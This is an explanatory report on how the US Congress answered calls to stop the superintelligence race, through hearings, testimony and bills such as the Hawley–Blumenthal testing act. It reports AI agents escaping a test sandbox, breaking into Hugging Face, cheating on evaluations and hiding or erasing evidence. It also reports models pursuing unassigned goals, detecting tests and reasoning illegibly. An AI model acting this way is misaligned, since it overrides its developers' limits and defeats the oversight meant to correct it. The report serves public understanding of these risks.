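# How the US Congress has responded to calls to stop the race to superintelligence

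## What was Congress asked to stop, and what can it do?

Since 2023, scientists, campaigners and some employees of AI companies have asked governments, including the US Congress, to stop or slow efforts to build artificial intelligence that would surpass human abilities. These calls intensified in October 2025, and again in the summer of 2026 after AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) run by OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, broke into another firm's computers. Members of Congress responded with hearings, letters to company heads, investigations and bills. None of the bills had become law by 4 December 2026, a month before Democrats were due to take over both chambers from the Republicans.

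### The terms

Superintelligence means AI that exceeds human cognitive ability across most or all domains. The exact definition matters because some members of Congress want to outlaw it. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of powerful technology, uses a stricter definition in the background note to its petition, the *Statement on Superintelligence*: AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". A system that outdid people in most fields but remained poor at negotiation might meet the first definition but not the institute's. Anyone drafting a statute has to choose one of these definitions or write another.

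Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is less advanced than superintelligence. The term means AI that roughly equals human ability across most cognitive tasks. There is no agreed test for AGI, so any company's claim that its AI is near that level, or past it, is hard to check.

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. GPT-4 was one in 2023 but no longer is. Because "most capable" is hard to enforce in law, drafters usually use something measurable, such as the size of the developer or the amount of arithmetic used to train the model. A compute threshold is the number of arithmetic operations in training above which a legal duty applies. For a language model, that number is usually estimated as six times the number of parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) times the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text. A model with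 500 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens therefore needs about 6 × 500 billion × 10 trillion operations, or 3 × 10^25. That is above the 10^25 threshold in the European Union's AI Act but below the 10^26 threshold in President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump later revoked.

A compute threshold is convenient because developers can calculate how much compute a model will use before training starts. But compute is only a proxy for capability. As training methods improve, companies can build equally capable models with less compute, so a threshold that covered the worrying models in one year may miss them a few years later.

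Recursive self-improvement means AI systems designing or training more capable AI systems with little human involvement. Loss of control means that people can no longer direct, correct or shut down an AI system. Many of those who want to stop or slow development fear that self-improvement would lead to loss of control, because new systems would arrive faster than anyone could understand the old ones. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, thinks recursive self-improvement began in roughly the summer of 2026 (*We Must Pace the Frontier*, 2026). He bases this largely on what Anthropic and OpenAI have published about their own work, and outsiders have few ways of checking it.

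### A ban, a pause and a slower pace

A call to stop the race can mean a ban on superintelligence, a pause in frontier AI development, or slower, coordinated development. People confuse these, partly because some politicians want more than one. For example, the bill that Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Greg Casar of Texas announced in September 2026 contains both a ban and a pause.

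The oldest request is for a pause. In March 2023 Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and many others signed an open letter asking developers to halt the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Fox News reported that if companies refused, the signatories wanted government to "step in and institute a moratorium". Such a pause affects work already under way, because a company would have to delay or interrupt training runs, and it ends on a set date or when stated conditions are met. Congress was hardly ready for the question, and none of the four members in the Fox News report took up the moratorium. Senator Lindsey Graham of South Carolina said he was "not very" familiar with the new chatbots, though he thought the field needed oversight. Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene of Georgia complained that ChatGPT leaned left, and Representative Dan Meuser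 of Pennsylvania wanted the country to embrace the technology.

A ban on superintelligence would apply to systems that companies are still trying to build. The best-known call for one is the Statement on Superintelligence of 22 October 2025. Its signatories want "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence", which governments should not lift until most scientists agree that developers can build it safely and keep it under control, and the public strongly supports building it. The signatories span a wide political range. Bloomberg Government's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) listed among them the Duke and Duchess of Sussex, the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and Steve Bannon, once Donald Trump's chief strategist. The Statement has drawn more than 71,000 signatures, including 5,000 gathered by the campaign group Ekō. In its press release, the Future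 of Life Institute proposed that companies instead build AI tools that help people flourish and solve pressing problems, which in practice means narrower systems that stay under human control.

The Statement falls between a ban and a pause. Like a pause, it sets conditions for lifting the prohibition, but it gives no date and does not say who would judge whether scientists agree or the public has consented. Congress would have to either give an agency the power to certify that the conditions are met or pass a prohibition with no end date and leave repeal to a later Congress. Like any ban on a future technology, a workable law would also have to draw its line short of the technology itself, because nobody can be sure in advance which training run would produce superintelligence. The position of that line would determine how much present-day development the ban covers.

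In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of frontier AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a short letter asking "that the U.S. government support an international effort" to develop the "tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They did not ask for a stop or a pause. They wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress", wording that Fortune (2026) called careful and slightly vague. According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, they reasoned that no single company or country can slow things down alone. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) endorsed the request but pointed out that it was for preparation for later coordination and would not change the current pace of work. Congress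 could grant everything in the letter by funding research and diplomacy.

Amodei asked for more than his employees had. "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models," he wrote in September, though he added that "pacing does not mean halting model training or technical progress". He proposed three steps. First, companies would give outside evaluators the same kind of ongoing access that employees have, so that they could independently verify safety promises. Anthropic committed to this immediately, and Amodei wanted governments to require it of the other frontier companies. Second, AI companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Third, democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones, to the extent that it could be verified. Congress has a clear role in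 the first two steps. Only a government can force an unwilling company to admit evaluators, and Amodei acknowledged that some forms of coordination between companies are legally difficult without government support, presumably because an agreement between rivals to hold back their products could violate competition law.

Amodei had seen little value in the pause proposed in 2023 because he didn't see what anyone would have done with the time. He compared studying the safety of the models of that time to trying to learn human psychology from experiments on bacteria. He thinks researchers can learn a great deal from current models, so even an extra year or two before systems reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger. Someone who signed the Statement might accept all of this and still object that pacing doesn't change where development is headed. Under Amodei's plan,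 companies including Anthropic would continue towards more powerful systems, with more checks along the way.

### July to September 2026

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which runs an online library where developers share AI models and data. OpenAI had been testing its models' skill at cyberattacks, with reduced safeguards, when the agents escaped the isolated test environment and reached the internet. They downloaded four private code repositories, according to OpenAI's technical account, as reported in *OpenAI calls Hugging Face cyber breach ‘warning shot’ over autonomous AI agents* (Avcioglu, 2026). OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July, told Hugging Face the next day and told the public on 21 July, calling it an "unprecedented cyber incident" (Fatimah, 2026, *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*). The company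 said the breach had not affected its customers' data. Around 700 agents took part, according to *Over 700 AI agents exchanged thousands of messages in Hugging Face hack* (Hindustan Times, 2026), and investigators found that they had tried to hide or erase evidence of their actions.

The direct harm was small, as Amodei conceded, but he feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm with the same disposition could take over much of the internet's infrastructure. That is one executive's forecast, not based on any measurement. Still, the breach gave members of Congress an actual event, with dates and a victim, which the 2023 letter could not. Anthropic announced at about the same time that its models, like OpenAI's, had escaped test environments and gained unauthorised access to real computer systems.

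On 8 September Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who had also worked at OpenAI, announced on X that he was resigning. He accused the two companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives" (MPR News, *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development*, 2026). His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. He had been at Anthropic for only four months and gave up his equity by leaving (Solender, *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*, 2026).

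Coxon claimed that people who build AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all" by the end of the decade. Colleagues who stayed at Anthropic supported his account of the belief, though not quite the date. Evan Hubinger put the chance at more than 10% within the next ten years, Common Dreams reported. Their replies are good evidence that some insiders hold this belief, but much weaker evidence that it is true. One senior Democrat on a House or Senate committee told Solender anonymously that Coxon was wrong and that people who make such extreme predictions usually undermine their own credibility. Even so, dozens of members, most of them Democrats, called for urgent action within days.

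Amodei published his essay on 12 September, four days after the resignation, and gave the Hugging Face breach and the start of recursive self-improvement as his reasons for writing it. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed the same day and promised to admit independent evaluators as well, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race*. Within a week, members of Congress had heard from a former employee who thought the companies reckless and from the head of the company he had left, who wanted everyone to slow down together.

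### How members can respond

The easiest response is a letter, which any member can send and a company can ignore. On 10 September Senator Chris Van Hollen, a Maryland Democrat, called on Altman to give federal cybersecurity agencies the information they need to judge the safety of OpenAI's models. The same day Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, opened an investigation into the Hugging Face breach, as Scripps News reported. Hawley leads a Senate subcommittee, and committees can back their questions with a subpoena, a legal order to produce documents or testify. An investigation can establish what happened, but it cannot by itself impose rules on how a company builds AI.

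In a hearing, a committee questions witnesses in public and puts their answers on the record. The chair, who comes from the majority party, decides whether to hold one, so members of the minority can usually only ask. Casar asked for a hearing after Coxon resigned, calling the matter an emergency. Representative Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, proposed a special session of Congress on AI, and Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, proposed a bipartisan select committee, a temporary panel for a single subject. Some members disliked Gallego's idea because the panel might intrude on the jurisdiction of existing committees. Such panels also may not lead to action. In 2024, a bipartisan Senate working group under Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, recommended that the country spend at least $32 billion over three years on AI development and safeguards, and Congress did little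 about it.

To place a lasting duty or prohibition on AI developers, Congress has to pass a bill. Any member can introduce one alone, so a bill's introduction is not evidence of wider support. The chamber then refers the bill to the committee that covers its subject. No single committee covers AI, so a bill may go to the committee for commerce, the judiciary, science or homeland security, and in the House to several at once. Most bills die at this stage because a chair has no duty to take them up. If the chair does act, the committee may hold a hearing. It then reviews and amends the text in a meeting called a markup, and votes on whether to send the bill to the full chamber.

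In the House, the majority's leaders control which bills reach the floor, and a bill passes with a simple majority. Members can go around the leadership with a discharge petition, which needs 218 signatures and seldom succeeds. Passing a bill is harder in the Senate, where senators can prolong debate on most bills indefinitely. Ending debate takes cloture, a vote that needs 60 of the 100 senators. Once debate ends, the bill itself needs only a simple majority.

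Both chambers must pass the same text before it goes to the president, who can sign or veto it. Congress can override a veto with two-thirds of the votes in each chamber. If the president does nothing for ten days, not counting Sundays, the bill becomes law without a signature, unless Congress has adjourned and so prevented its return. Sponsors who cannot get a bill through on its own sometimes attach it to one that Congress feels obliged to pass, such as the annual defence bill.

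Republicans held both the House and the Senate throughout 2025 and 2026. They chaired every standing committee and set the floor schedule in both chambers, so a Democratic sponsor needed Republican consent at each step. Republican sponsors also needed Democratic votes, because their party had 53 Senate seats after the 2024 election, seven short of the 60 needed to end debate on a bill. Bills that have not passed lapse when a two-year Congress ends, and the current one ends on 3 January 2027. After the Democrats' victories in November 2026, reintroduced bills will go to committees with Democratic chairs, but they will still need 60 votes in the Senate, and President Trump can still veto them.

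## What have witnesses told Congress about superintelligence?

### Testimony in 2023 and 2024

On 16 May 2023, two months after the open letter that asked for a pause, Sam Altman testified before the Senate Judiciary Committee's subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law. Christina Montgomery of IBM and Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who had signed the letter, testified with him. Richard Blumenthal, the Connecticut Democrat who chaired the subcommittee, quoted Altman's 2015 statement that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Blumenthal suggested that Altman might have been thinking of the effect on jobs, which was Blumenthal's own nightmare. Altman's reply was about jobs, and Marcus objected that unemployment was not Altman's worst fear and that the senators ought to find out what was. Altman then said he feared that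 the industry could do the world significant harm.

One senator, the Louisiana Republican John Kennedy, did bring up extinction. He told the witnesses to assume that a "berserk wing" of the AI community might kill everyone, on purpose or by accident, and to name the reforms they would make. Altman wanted a new agency to license the most capable models and revoke licences if necessary. He also wanted independent audits and safety standards, including a test of whether a model could copy itself and escape onto the internet. He did not ask for a pause, though he said OpenAI was not training GPT-5 at the time. Blumenthal did not want a pause either, because he expected the rest of the world to carry on.

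The same subcommittee heard much more about superhuman AI on 25 July 2023, from Dario Amodei, Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal and Stuart Russell of Berkeley. Amodei concentrated on biological weapons, which he thought AI could help many more people make within two or three years. He thought the danger from autonomous AI was further off. Bengio said he had once thought human-level AI was decades or even centuries away, but now believed developers could build it within two decades and possibly within a few years. He wanted governments to fund defences against AI that escapes control.

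Russell asked how people could keep power forever over machines more powerful than themselves. He valued AGI at $14 quadrillion or more to show how strong the incentive to build it was. His proposals included a kill switch that would have to activate if a system broke into other computers or copied itself. OpenAI's agents broke into other computers three years later.

Blumenthal's idea of the danger had changed by then. Superhuman AI made him think of a system that might decide by itself to develop a pandemic virus or poison Washington's water supply. In September he and Josh Hawley, the subcommittee's senior Republican, published a legislative framework that proposed a licensing body but contained no statutory text.

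Meanwhile Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, moved much of the Senate's work on AI into nine closed meetings called AI Insight Forums. At the first, in September 2023, more than 60 senators listened to Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg, Altman and others but were not allowed to speak, according to Raw Story's *Who runs Washington?*. Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, complained that her state hadn't sent her there "not to ask questions". Hawley boycotted the meeting. Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, was pleasantly surprised by how much she learned. Musk warned of a "civilization risk" from AI, but senators could not ask him why he believed there was one.

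Max Tegmark, the MIT professor who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, spoke at the second forum on 24 October. Its theme was "transformative innovation", and the other guests included the investor Marc Andreessen and the heads of several technology companies. Tegmark told the Washington Examiner (*Organizer of AI 'pause' letter warns Congress is not moving fast enough*) that he had tried to raise superintelligence there, but another speaker had recommended leaving it out. He distinguished commercial AI such as ChatGPT from superintelligence, which he thought could make humans "completely obsolete" and could arrive within three years. Those three years have passed. His prediction wasn't exactly wrong, because he said only "could", but members who have heard several such dates have some reason to discount the next one. He advised Congress to copy the regulation of biotechnology, with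 a new agency to set safety standards and a requirement that companies prove through audits and quantitative analysis that their products are safe.

On 17 September 2024, Blumenthal and Hawley's subcommittee heard from four people who had left AI companies: Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board; William Saunders, a former OpenAI researcher; David Evan Harris, formerly of Meta; and Margaret Mitchell, formerly of Google. Toner said that the leading companies treated building AGI as a serious goal, while outsiders tended to treat it as science fiction or marketing. Saunders found it plausible that a company would build AGI in as little as three years, and he said nobody knew how to make sure that such a system would be safe and controlled. In his opening remarks, Blumenthal had mentioned predictions that AGI would arrive in one to three years.

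The witnesses also asked for legal protection for employees who report dangers. In May 2025 Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, introduced a whistleblower bill with co-sponsors from both parties. This is the clearest case of senators proposing a law that witnesses had asked for, although the bill would not restrict what companies can build.

### 2025 and the spring of 2026

National security committees took up the subject next. On 25 March 2025, Jim Mitre, a vice president at the research organisation RAND, testified before the Senate Armed Services Committee's cybersecurity subcommittee. In *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (Mitre, 2025), he asked what the government would do if an AI company announced a model equal to a million programmers, each as capable as the top 1% of human ones. He worried that such a model would upset the balance between cyber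 attack and defence. Another of the five problems was AI that acts as an agent without anyone's direction. Mitre was asking senators to prepare for AGI rather than prevent it.

The House select committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party held a hearing on AI on 25 June 2025. The witnesses were Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, Mark Beall of the advocacy group AI Policy Network, and defence analyst Thomas Mahnken. Clark said extremely powerful systems might arrive within about two years and recommended export controls on chips and government testing of models. Beall, a former Pentagon official, wanted the United States to win the commercial and military competition with China but warned against racing to build a superintelligence that neither country could control.

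Although the committee focuses on China, some members also raised the risks of American AI. Raja Krishnamoorthi of Illinois, the committee's senior Democrat, said nobody should release advanced AI, American or Chinese, until it was safe, and that he was working on an AGI safety bill. Jill Tokuda, a Hawaii Democrat, called artificial superintelligence one of the largest existential threats. She asked whether any country, including the United States, that lost control of its AI could create an independent actor that every nation would have to deal with. Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican on the committee, later joined Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, in proposing the AI Kill Switch Act.

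By April 2026 such questions were coming from members with no particular connection to AI policy. On 16 April a subcommittee of the House Oversight Committee held a roundtable with AI executives, academics and policy specialists. *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026), an article on the website of Rep. Dave Min's office, reports that Eli Crane, an Arizona Republican and former Navy SEAL, accepted that AI was here to stay but asked whether anyone on the panel believed that "we might be simultaneously engineering our own destruction". Robert Atkinson, who founded a technology think tank, replied that he didn't think AI would kill people, but he wanted the government to fund safety research seriously because "we need to know a lot more about how the models work". Beall, who also attended, warned this time that the country would lose its edge in AI if Congress failed to deal with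 the main national security concerns.

In the rest of the discussion, Eric Burlison, a Missouri Republican, praised a panellist's automated factories and asked how congressional districts could attract AI firms. Other members asked about sexual images made with real people's likenesses, government data typed into chatbots, and military AI that might refuse to kill. Maxwell Frost, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, said he had no faith that Congress would adopt sensible guardrails, and imagined it in ten years with "the house on fire".

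Two weeks later, on 29 April, Bernie Sanders livestreamed a 75-minute panel from the Capitol with Tegmark, the Montreal researcher David Krueger and, by video, two senior Chinese specialists, Zeng Yi and Xue Lan. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Sanders Convenes Chinese and American Computer Scientists* (2026), all four agreed that Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10% to 20% chance of AI wiping out humanity did not overstate the danger. Tegmark thought the risk of civilisational collapse from unregulated development was probably much higher than 20%. Their agreement is weak evidence, because Sanders had chosen all four, but the panel let an American audience hear Chinese experts say that the danger was real. Zeng thought current systems already posed catastrophic risks because people overestimate what they understand. Xue called international efforts to govern AI "fragmented".

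Sanders complained that the Senate had held "no serious discussion" of the threat. That was a little unfair given the hearings of 2023 and 2024, though none had led to a vote.

### Sanders's briefing of 16 September 2026

After the Hugging Face breach, Sanders arranged a private, bipartisan briefing for senators. Hinton, Tegmark and Ajeya Cotra, who had helped investigate the breach, were to speak for an hour. Nobody from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Meta was on the programme (Stan, 2026, *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers*). The briefing was not a hearing, although Common Dreams' *Sanders Sets Briefing on 'Extraordinary Dangers' Posed by Breakneck AI Development* calls it one. Sanders, who sits with the Democratic minority, could invite colleagues and guests but could not put witnesses under oath or create an official record.

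There is no public list of who attended. NDTV Profit's *‘Godfather of AI’ Geoffrey Hinton Warns Congress To Act* (2026), which relays an NBC News report, describes Hinton addressing members of Congress behind closed doors but doesn't name them. Press accounts quote Lieu as well as Sanders, so at least one House member was following the event closely, though a comment to reporters doesn't prove that Lieu attended. The invitation was bipartisan, but it is unclear how many Republicans accepted, so the label doesn't show how far Sanders's concern had spread.

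The coverage is almost entirely about Hinton. Asked how long lawmakers had to act, he replied: "Maybe a year, but not much more than a year." In a separate answer, he said that predictions for superintelligence had come down from 30 or 50 years to 10 or 20, and that many researchers now expected it in only a few. Hinton gave the one-year figure as a deadline for safeguards, but Cumhuriyet's *Nobel ödüllü bilim insanı Geoffrey Hinton yapay zeka konusunda uyarıda bulundu*, from Turkey, combines the two answers, so that he seems to expect superintelligence itself in about a year. Mint's *‘Godfather of AI’ Geoffrey Hinton warns humans running out of time* instead applies the forecast to AGI, which is less demanding than superintelligence.

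Hinton based the one-year figure on recursive self-improvement. He told reporters afterwards that AI "has now reached the point where AI is designing better AI" and would get out of control unless governments did something. "We need to slow down," he said. He called the Hugging Face breach a "little Chernobyl". Hinton knows as much as anyone about how neural networks learn, but he left Google in 2023 and has no inside view of how much AI research the companies have automated since. He also offered no calculation for the figure. A reasonable member of Congress could take it as a sign of how urgent an expert thinks the problem is and still want a better basis for a statute.

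Cotra's published forecasts were less abrupt. In 2022 she argued that unchecked development would probably lead to a full takeover by AI, and in 2023 she gave roughly even odds that AI would be making most important economic and social decisions by about 2040, according to Common Dreams. The speakers Sanders invited shared a view of where AI was heading but had not always agreed on how soon it would get there. It is unknown whether the senators pressed them on the difference.

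Lieu said afterwards that something out of science fiction had really happened, and that people must control AI, never the other way round. Sanders sensed growing urgency among members before the House adjourned for the midterm elections.

### The "Rogue AI" hearing of 30 September 2026

Two weeks later, Hawley held a public hearing in the subcommittee he chairs, the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs subcommittee on disaster management, the District of Columbia and the census. He had already written to Altman about the breach. According to Common Dreams' *Hawley Probe Into AI Breakout Called an Important Step*, the letter accused OpenAI of knowing about its agents' "rogue behavior" and letting them keep working for weeks. Hawley also cited the extinction warnings that Anthropic researchers had made that week. He gave Altman until 1 October, the day after the hearing, to answer.

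Hawley told the subcommittee that he had invited Altman, who had declined. According to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026), an OpenAI spokesperson replied that the invitation had arrived only five days before the hearing and that the company had held dozens of meetings with members in recent weeks. Short notice is a fair excuse for a chief executive, but it doesn't explain why nobody else from OpenAI came. Senators could question Altman in public in 2023, but in 2026 they had to ask outsiders what his company's agents had done.

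#### Daniel Kokotajlo

Kokotajlo (2026) made the most complete argument about superintelligence, in *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*. His job at OpenAI included forecasting the future of AI, and he resigned partly because he was losing confidence that the company would behave responsibly. He now leads the AI Futures Project, a small research nonprofit.

He began by saying that Anthropic and OpenAI are racing to build AI that is better than the best humans at everything, as well as faster and cheaper. They plan to do this by automating AI research. AI systems already write almost all the code at companies like these, and the companies are starting to train them to do the rest of the research.

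Kokotajlo gave about a 50% chance that AI systems will reach this step, carrying out the whole AI research process, by the end of 2028. That figure is not his estimate of the chance of superintelligence or catastrophe by then. He presented it as a personal guess and did not explain how he reached it in his five minutes. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deception, told the same hearing that companies could have fully automated AI researchers within two years. His timeline is close to Kokotajlo's, but saying that something could happen is a weaker claim than giving it even odds.

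Kokotajlo then described what a company would look like after automating its research. Its swarms of agents would be hundreds of times larger than the one that attacked Hugging Face, which had about a thousand. People at AI companies now act like managers of AI employees. He said they would come to resemble the board of directors of a firm staffed entirely by AI, and would depend on the staff's own explanations to know what was going on. He quoted Dan Selsam, an OpenAI researcher, who admits that he barely looks at raw code any more and struggles to engage deeply with his models' explanations.

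Kokotajlo said today's AI systems can't be fully trusted because they sometimes pursue goals that nobody gave them and sometimes hide it. He said the Hugging Face agents knew they were exceeding their assignment, even though they had received some alignment training, which teaches systems to behave as their developers intend, and had scored reasonably well on alignment tests. He described alignment science as closer to psychology than to engineering, and feared that companies in a hurry would mistake a temporary fix for a solution.

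Kokotajlo expects such mistakes to become harder to spot. Models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them, so good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence of how they behave elsewhere. Researchers have been able to follow a model's thinking by reading its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers, but he believes they are losing that ability. Models are also becoming superhuman at hacking, which would help them tamper with the records of what they did. He called it "a recipe for disaster" to put such systems "in charge of making the AIs that make the AIs", because an unnoticed fault could carry over into every later generation.

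Investigators did work out what the Hugging Face agents had done, despite the agents' efforts to hide it, which may suggest that present methods of oversight work, if slowly. But Hobbhahn's testimony supports the view that oversight will get worse. Ruben Gallego, the Arizona Democrat, asked him how long it would be before AI systems communicated in a form that people could no longer clearly interpret. "Minus 12 months," Hobbhahn answered. He explained that in the previous year researchers had seen one OpenAI model reason in something that was not entirely English and that they could not fully understand. Developers might train other models to translate, but he thought that solution "very brittle" and knew of no reliable one.

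Kokotajlo wanted far more transparency, but he did not ask the senators for a ban or a pause. OpenAI had let the nonprofit METR, which studies AI models and their risks, investigate only one of several incidents, and had given it six days on site. He compared METR to someone invited to Jurassic Park to investigate one death but not allowed to ask about the other escaped dinosaurs.

His other proposal was to move computing power away from automating research. By recent estimates, he said, OpenAI and Anthropic each spend around half of their compute on AI research and development. Cutting the share to 10%, for example, would slow the race considerably and free capacity for safety research and for customers, who would pay less. The idea is more concrete than most calls to slow down, but a limit on a share weakens as a company grows. If a company's total compute grew fivefold, 10% of it would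 equal the half it spends on research now. Congress would need to lower the share repeatedly or cap the absolute amount. Someone would also have to decide which computing counts as safety research.

Kokotajlo said that if the companies' promises to pace themselves were sincere, measured progress towards automated research at Anthropic and OpenAI would slow down. Outsiders could use this as a test only if the companies published the measurements, so it relies on the transparency he asked for first.

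#### Chris Painter and Paul Ohm

Chris Painter, METR's president, supplied most of the hearing's facts about the breach. *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) reports his testimony that OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents in a cybersecurity evaluation. Roughly 1,200 of them joined a shared message board, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face. The agents had worked out ways to cheat on the tests and then spent days trying to conceal it. Painter called the attack "just an offshoot" of that more ambitious goal.

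Painter said agents can now finish tasks that would take human experts days. They work so fast, and in such numbers, that people often can't check what they do in detail, so companies use AI systems to watch other AI systems. This account of present practice supports Kokotajlo's premise without relying on a forecast. As a remedy, Painter wanted companies and the government to tell the public more about what frontier models can do, how well safeguards work and when agents misbehave (Krishnan, 2026, *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident*). Because METR works with the companies it studies, it sees things that other outsiders don't, but only as much as each company will show it.

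Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, explained that the Federal Trade Commission can already act against unfair or deceptive practices, and that state tort law lets people sue over negligence or a defective product. Ohm admired the flexibility of the common law, which judges have adapted to new technology for centuries, but he expected "a lot of confusing case law" and thought a clear statute would be better. The day before, a group called Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology had sued OpenAI in California over the breach. The group wants a court order to keep the company's agents out of other people's computers. OpenAI says the suit has no merit.

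Criminal law is a worse fit because hacking statutes usually require prosecutors to prove intent, and legislators wrote that requirement with human offenders in mind. If an AI agent breaks into a company that none of its developers meant to attack, it is hard to say whose intent counts. Ohm urged Congress to consider strict liability for physical injury, death or damage to critical infrastructure. Under strict liability, a developer pays for harm even if nobody can show that it was careless. Hawley, who was already preparing a liability bill, liked this proposal best. But liability makes a company pay only after the harm has happened, so it offers little protection against the loss of control that Kokotajlo described, which might leave no functioning court to sue in.

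Kurt Gaudette of Dragos, an industrial cybersecurity firm, testified only about attacks on infrastructure. He told senators about an AI system that directed an attacker towards the control network of a water utility in Monterrey, Mexico, and tried thousands of password combinations. The attempt failed because the utility had changed its default passwords. Superintelligence was only one of the hearing's subjects. Senators also wanted advice on protecting government computer systems, LaCasse reported in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability*.

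#### The senators' replies

Andy Kim of New Jersey, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, worried that nobody knows how many incidents occur, since companies may never report many of them. He also opposed relying on voluntary commitments, which he said could be "just empty declarations". The day before, AI executives had signed a White House document on internal controls and audits that President Trump called "morally binding". Blumenthal pointed out that a company could decide it was no longer morally bound. He urged colleagues to support the bill he and Hawley had written, which would have the Department of Energy test advanced AI for risks including loss of control.

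In the published accounts, neither Democrat took up Kokotajlo's proposal on compute. They wanted mandatory standards and reviews, which would let development continue under inspection. Ashley Moody, a Florida Republican, asked about incident reporting, fraud and harm to children. Several senators argued over whether restraint would help China. The subcommittee ended the session without agreeing on a next step.

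### Did the testimony lead to bills?

Between 2023 and 2026, questions about loss of control became ordinary among Republicans such as Crane as well as Democrats. Members' questions also became more specific once there was an incident to discuss. In 2023 senators asked what AI might do one day and what sort of agency should license it. In September 2026 they asked who should pay for a break-in, how many others had gone unreported, and how anyone could monitor reasoning they cannot read.

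The hearings do not show that Congress as a whole had changed its mind, because members who question AI witnesses are more interested in the subject than those who stay away. Hawley and Blumenthal, for example, ran the 2023 and 2024 hearings and both took part again in 2026.

The testimony of 2023 and 2024 seems to have influenced the proposals that followed it, first the Blumenthal–Hawley framework and then Grassley's whistleblower bill. In September 2026 the proposals came first. Sanders was already promising a permanent ban on superintelligence the day before his briefing (KPCW, *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon call for curbs on AI*, 2026), and Hawley announced his liability bill the day before his hearing. Both men had decided what they wanted and chose witnesses who could help them argue for it. They needed to persuade other senators, and *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*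 (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported on 29 September that it was unclear whether a bipartisan bill could even be introduced before the election.

Merve Hickok and Marc Rotenberg, who have both testified to Congress about technology, argue that Schumer's private forums contributed to the failure of several AI bills by leaving the press and the public with little understanding of the proposals or of the need to act. Their essay, *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI* (2026), is addressed to the incoming Democratic majority. Schumer blamed Republicans for walking away from negotiations. The essay makes a good case for an open record, as the uncertainty about who attended Sanders's briefing shows. But secrecy can't be the main reason for the lack of legislation on superintelligence, because Congress also didn't pass a law after Altman, Bengio, Russell, Toner and Saunders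 testified in public.

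## What would the Hawley–Blumenthal testing bill require?

On 29 September 2025, about three weeks before the Statement on Superintelligence, Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced S. 2938, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*. The bill would require developers of the largest AI models to take part in a Department of Energy testing programme, and bar them from releasing a model unless they did. The department would use what it learned to advise Congress on permanent rules, including what to do if superintelligence seemed likely.

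In 2023 the two senators wanted a licensing body. Their bill postpones that decision and tells the department to work out what licensing rules might look like. The bill had a bipartisan predecessor, the Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act, which a group of senators led by Mitt Romney, a Utah Republican, proposed in December 2024. It would have created an office in the Commerce Department to review frontier models that might help people make biological, chemical or nuclear weapons or carry out cyberattacks, but it lapsed within weeks, when that Congress ended. Romney's group was mainly worried about how people might misuse AI, while Hawley and Blumenthal also wanted the government to test for AI that acts against its developers' wishes.

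### Which models and developers would it cover?

The bill applies to AI systems trained with more than 10^26 operations, the threshold President Biden used in 2023. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes this threshold as deliberately high, meant to cover frontier models but not routine commercial AI. The bill would not cover an equally capable model trained with less compute.

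The Energy secretary could propose a new definition, and Biometric Update describes this as a way to keep the threshold in line with technical progress. But the new definition would take effect only after Congress enacted a joint resolution approving it, so correcting the threshold could be almost as hard as passing a new law.

A covered developer is anyone who designs, produces, owns or substantially modifies such a system for use in interstate or foreign commerce. The definition includes taking steps to start a training run, so it can apply even if a company never releases the model. A firm that substantially modifies someone else's openly available model could have the same duties as the company that trained it.

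### How does it define superintelligence and loss of control?

The bill defines artificial superintelligence as AI that has, or could easily be modified to have, three characteristics. It can work autonomously for long stretches in open-ended environments, pursuing broad objectives. It can match or exceed human cognitive performance across most domains or tasks. It may also be able to change its own functions in ways that could plausibly get around human control, "posing substantial and unprecedented risks to humanity".

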